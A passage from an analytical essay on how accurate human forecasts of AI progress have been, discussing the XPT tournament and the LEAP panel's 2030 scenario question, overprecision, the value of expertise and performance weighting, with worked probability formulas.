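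### Misplaced centres or narrow ranges

A forecast can miss because its median is wrong or because its range is too narrow, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single result. Suppose the event happens in 2028, although the imaginary assessor's smooth curve gave it only a 3% chance of happening by then. She could have given it a higher chance by moving her median earlier, or by keeping her median and putting more probability on the next few years.

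Many results together can distinguish a misplaced centre from ranges that are too narrow, because ranges that are only too narrow miss on both sides. The AI results were all higher or earlier than most forecasters expected, which points to a misplaced centre. The climate results fell on the other side, so someone who pooled the two fields might conclude that the ranges were too narrow. Within each field, the centre seems to be the larger problem. But one wave of progress in language models drove all the AI results, so they are closer to one large miss than to several small ones.

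The LiveCodeBench result also shows only that the median forecast missed the actual score. The METR result points the same way but is incomplete. Neither shows that individual panelists' ranges were too narrow. A panelist with a median of 14% could have put her 75% quantile at 40%, and her range would then have included the actual score of 33%. The institute has each panelist's quantiles for such questions and could publish hit rates once enough of the questions resolve.

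Ranges as well as medians are available for two inputs to AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, by Hadshar, compares the tournament's forecasts with values used by the research group Epoch. For the yearly growth in spending, superforecasters gave a 90% range of 6.4% to 11%, and experts gave 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch used an 80% range of 34% to 91.4%. The superforecasters' range was narrow, but if Epoch was right, even doubling its upper end to 22% would have left it too low. Epoch's range is also an estimate, so the comparison shows a disagreement between forecasters and doesn't measure their accuracy.

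### From one year to twenty

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but it didn't favour either side of the debate. The correlations between near-term accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters may still prove better at long-range forecasts, but nobody can score those yet.

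The same short-range forecasting error can have different causes, and the cause determines how far a distant date should move. Suppose the assessor's median of 2046 assumes twenty years of steady progress, and by 2028 AI has made four years' worth of that progress on benchmarks. Sixteen years' worth remains. If progress continues at twice the pace she assumed, the rest will take eight years, and her median should move to 2036. If the first two years were a one-off burst, the rest will take sixteen, and her median should move only to 2044. If the benchmarks measured skills that matter little for transformative AI, she has no reason to move her median.

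Astral Codex Ten reports a similar disagreement among forecasting experts. Some regard the underestimates since 2022 as a single correlated failure and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts them slightly, works badly for AI. If they are right, the method behind the near-term errors will also have produced long-range dates that are too late. The tournament gives some support to both views. Participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended current trends, but that result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly.

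### The 2030 scenario question

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The experts' average was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% figure as the *chance* of the rapid scenario.

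In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning the election. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly less likely than not could reasonably answer 0%.

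The blogger titotal worked out what a careful panelist should have answered. Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it if it isn't. The expected share is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In an example with figures close to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if progress is slower, so the expected share is 35%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises squared errors. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the best answer would be the median share, 20%, which also differs from the expert's actual probability of 23%.

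The formula also works backwards:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

An answer of 23% means a 23% chance only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree on the correct scenario, or expects the panel's mistakes in the two directions to cancel out. It means a chance of less than 5% if a is 85% and b is 20%, and 26% if a is 60% and b is 10%. LEAP didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the published average. Some panelists probably gave their own probability anyway. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question in this way, and the long scenario descriptions made the mistake easy.

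The institute changed the report's wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much less informative, and readers can't tell from it which question each panelist had in mind.

Still, there is a good case for asking indirectly. People may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, so no one could score a direct forecast. A vote has a definite result, so the organisers can reward people for predicting it accurately. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own vote is worthless as evidence, but his forecast of other people's votes may be useful. A commenter added that asking about other people can reduce the temptation to give a socially acceptable answer.

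These arguments support asking the indirect question as well as the direct one, not instead of it. Titotal recommends asking first for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will win the most votes, and finally for the share of the panel that would recognise each scenario if it happened. The organisers could then score the votes and still learn what each expert believes about AI. The extra questions would take time. Titotal also accepts that the dispute concerns only one of 18 questions, and that the report's main findings rest on several of them.

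Bouchard also criticised the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, and no option described a standstill. Panelists may have treated the middle scenario as the normal one, as people did with the middle of a scale for inflation. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The same author announced that LEAP would include tests of framing. The institute's posts on the fourth and eighth surveys don't report any such tests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

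### Which findings carry over

The main argument for applying laboratory findings to forecasts of transformative AI is that the likely causes of the effects don't depend on the subject. People who can keep only a few cases in mind, or who take a scale as a hint, will do so whether the question is about presidents or AI. AI forecasters also get less feedback than weather forecasters, so they have had less chance to unlearn these habits. One argument against is that many participants in experiments invent an answer on the spot, while some panelists have built models of AI progress and defended their dates for years. An effect can also change direction with the subject, as when asking for the probability by a fixed time made people predict an earlier death but a later arrival of advanced AI.

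Format and wording clearly affect AI forecasts. AI Impacts found large differences between random halves of its sample, and tournament participants gave the same economic growth a lower chance of happening by 2100 than by 2070. A correction can't be carried over from one study to another, because even the direction of the effect can differ. Accuracy prizes and precise definitions plausibly reduce these effects on LEAP, but testing this would require giving randomly chosen panelists different versions of a question. Even precise definitions can't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

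*Overprecision* is plausible for AI dates, and LEAP gives a reason to expect it even before any outcomes are known. Across its questions, panelists' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in forecasts and disagreement between them for 51%. Suppose each panelist's uncertainty and the spread of the panelists' medians follow bell curves of equal width. If the true value is at the centre of those medians, half of the panelists' middle 50% ranges will contain it, which is the share calibration requires. Fewer will contain it if it is anywhere else, and only about a third will if it is one standard deviation of the medians from the centre. The ranges as a group can therefore be calibrated only if the centre is always right, and the AI benchmarks suggest that it isn't.

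This argument is limited because some of the disagreement may come from people who understood a question differently, and because the calculation covers only the middle half of each distribution. It also combines questions about money, benchmarks and working hours, and may not hold for dates. Asking panelists to widen their ranges would probably raise the hit rate, but a planner who needs the chance of AGI by 2031 would gain more from knowing whether the distributions are centred too late.

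*Expertise* improved the centre of people's ranges in the laboratory but did not make the ranges reliable. In the tournament, AI experts gave the actual AI results 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did, which is some evidence that expertise helps with short-range questions about AI. But when AI keeps beating expectations, whoever expects the most progress will score best, with or without special knowledge. Experts' errors on climate technology make it a serious possibility that this explains the AI experts' advantage. Whether they are also better at forecasting AI twenty years ahead is untested.

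*Performance weighting* is the hardest finding to transfer. Cooke's weights come from test questions in the expert's field, and the tournament's resolved questions could serve the same purpose. If w is a forecaster's weight and x is his or her long-range forecast, then

weighted average − ordinary average = covariance of w and x / average of w

Near-term accuracy was unrelated to views about catastrophe, so weighting forecasters by it would barely change the average forecast of catastrophic risk. It might still change forecasts of AI dates, which the institute didn't compare with accuracy. Taking the median of the group's forecasts has better support, at least over short periods. The median was more accurate than the typical participant by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat the algorithm that extended current trends.

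More tournament questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. The institute can then test whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. A "no" on the AGI question would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts forecast better, because they gave "yes" probabilities of only 1% and 9%.
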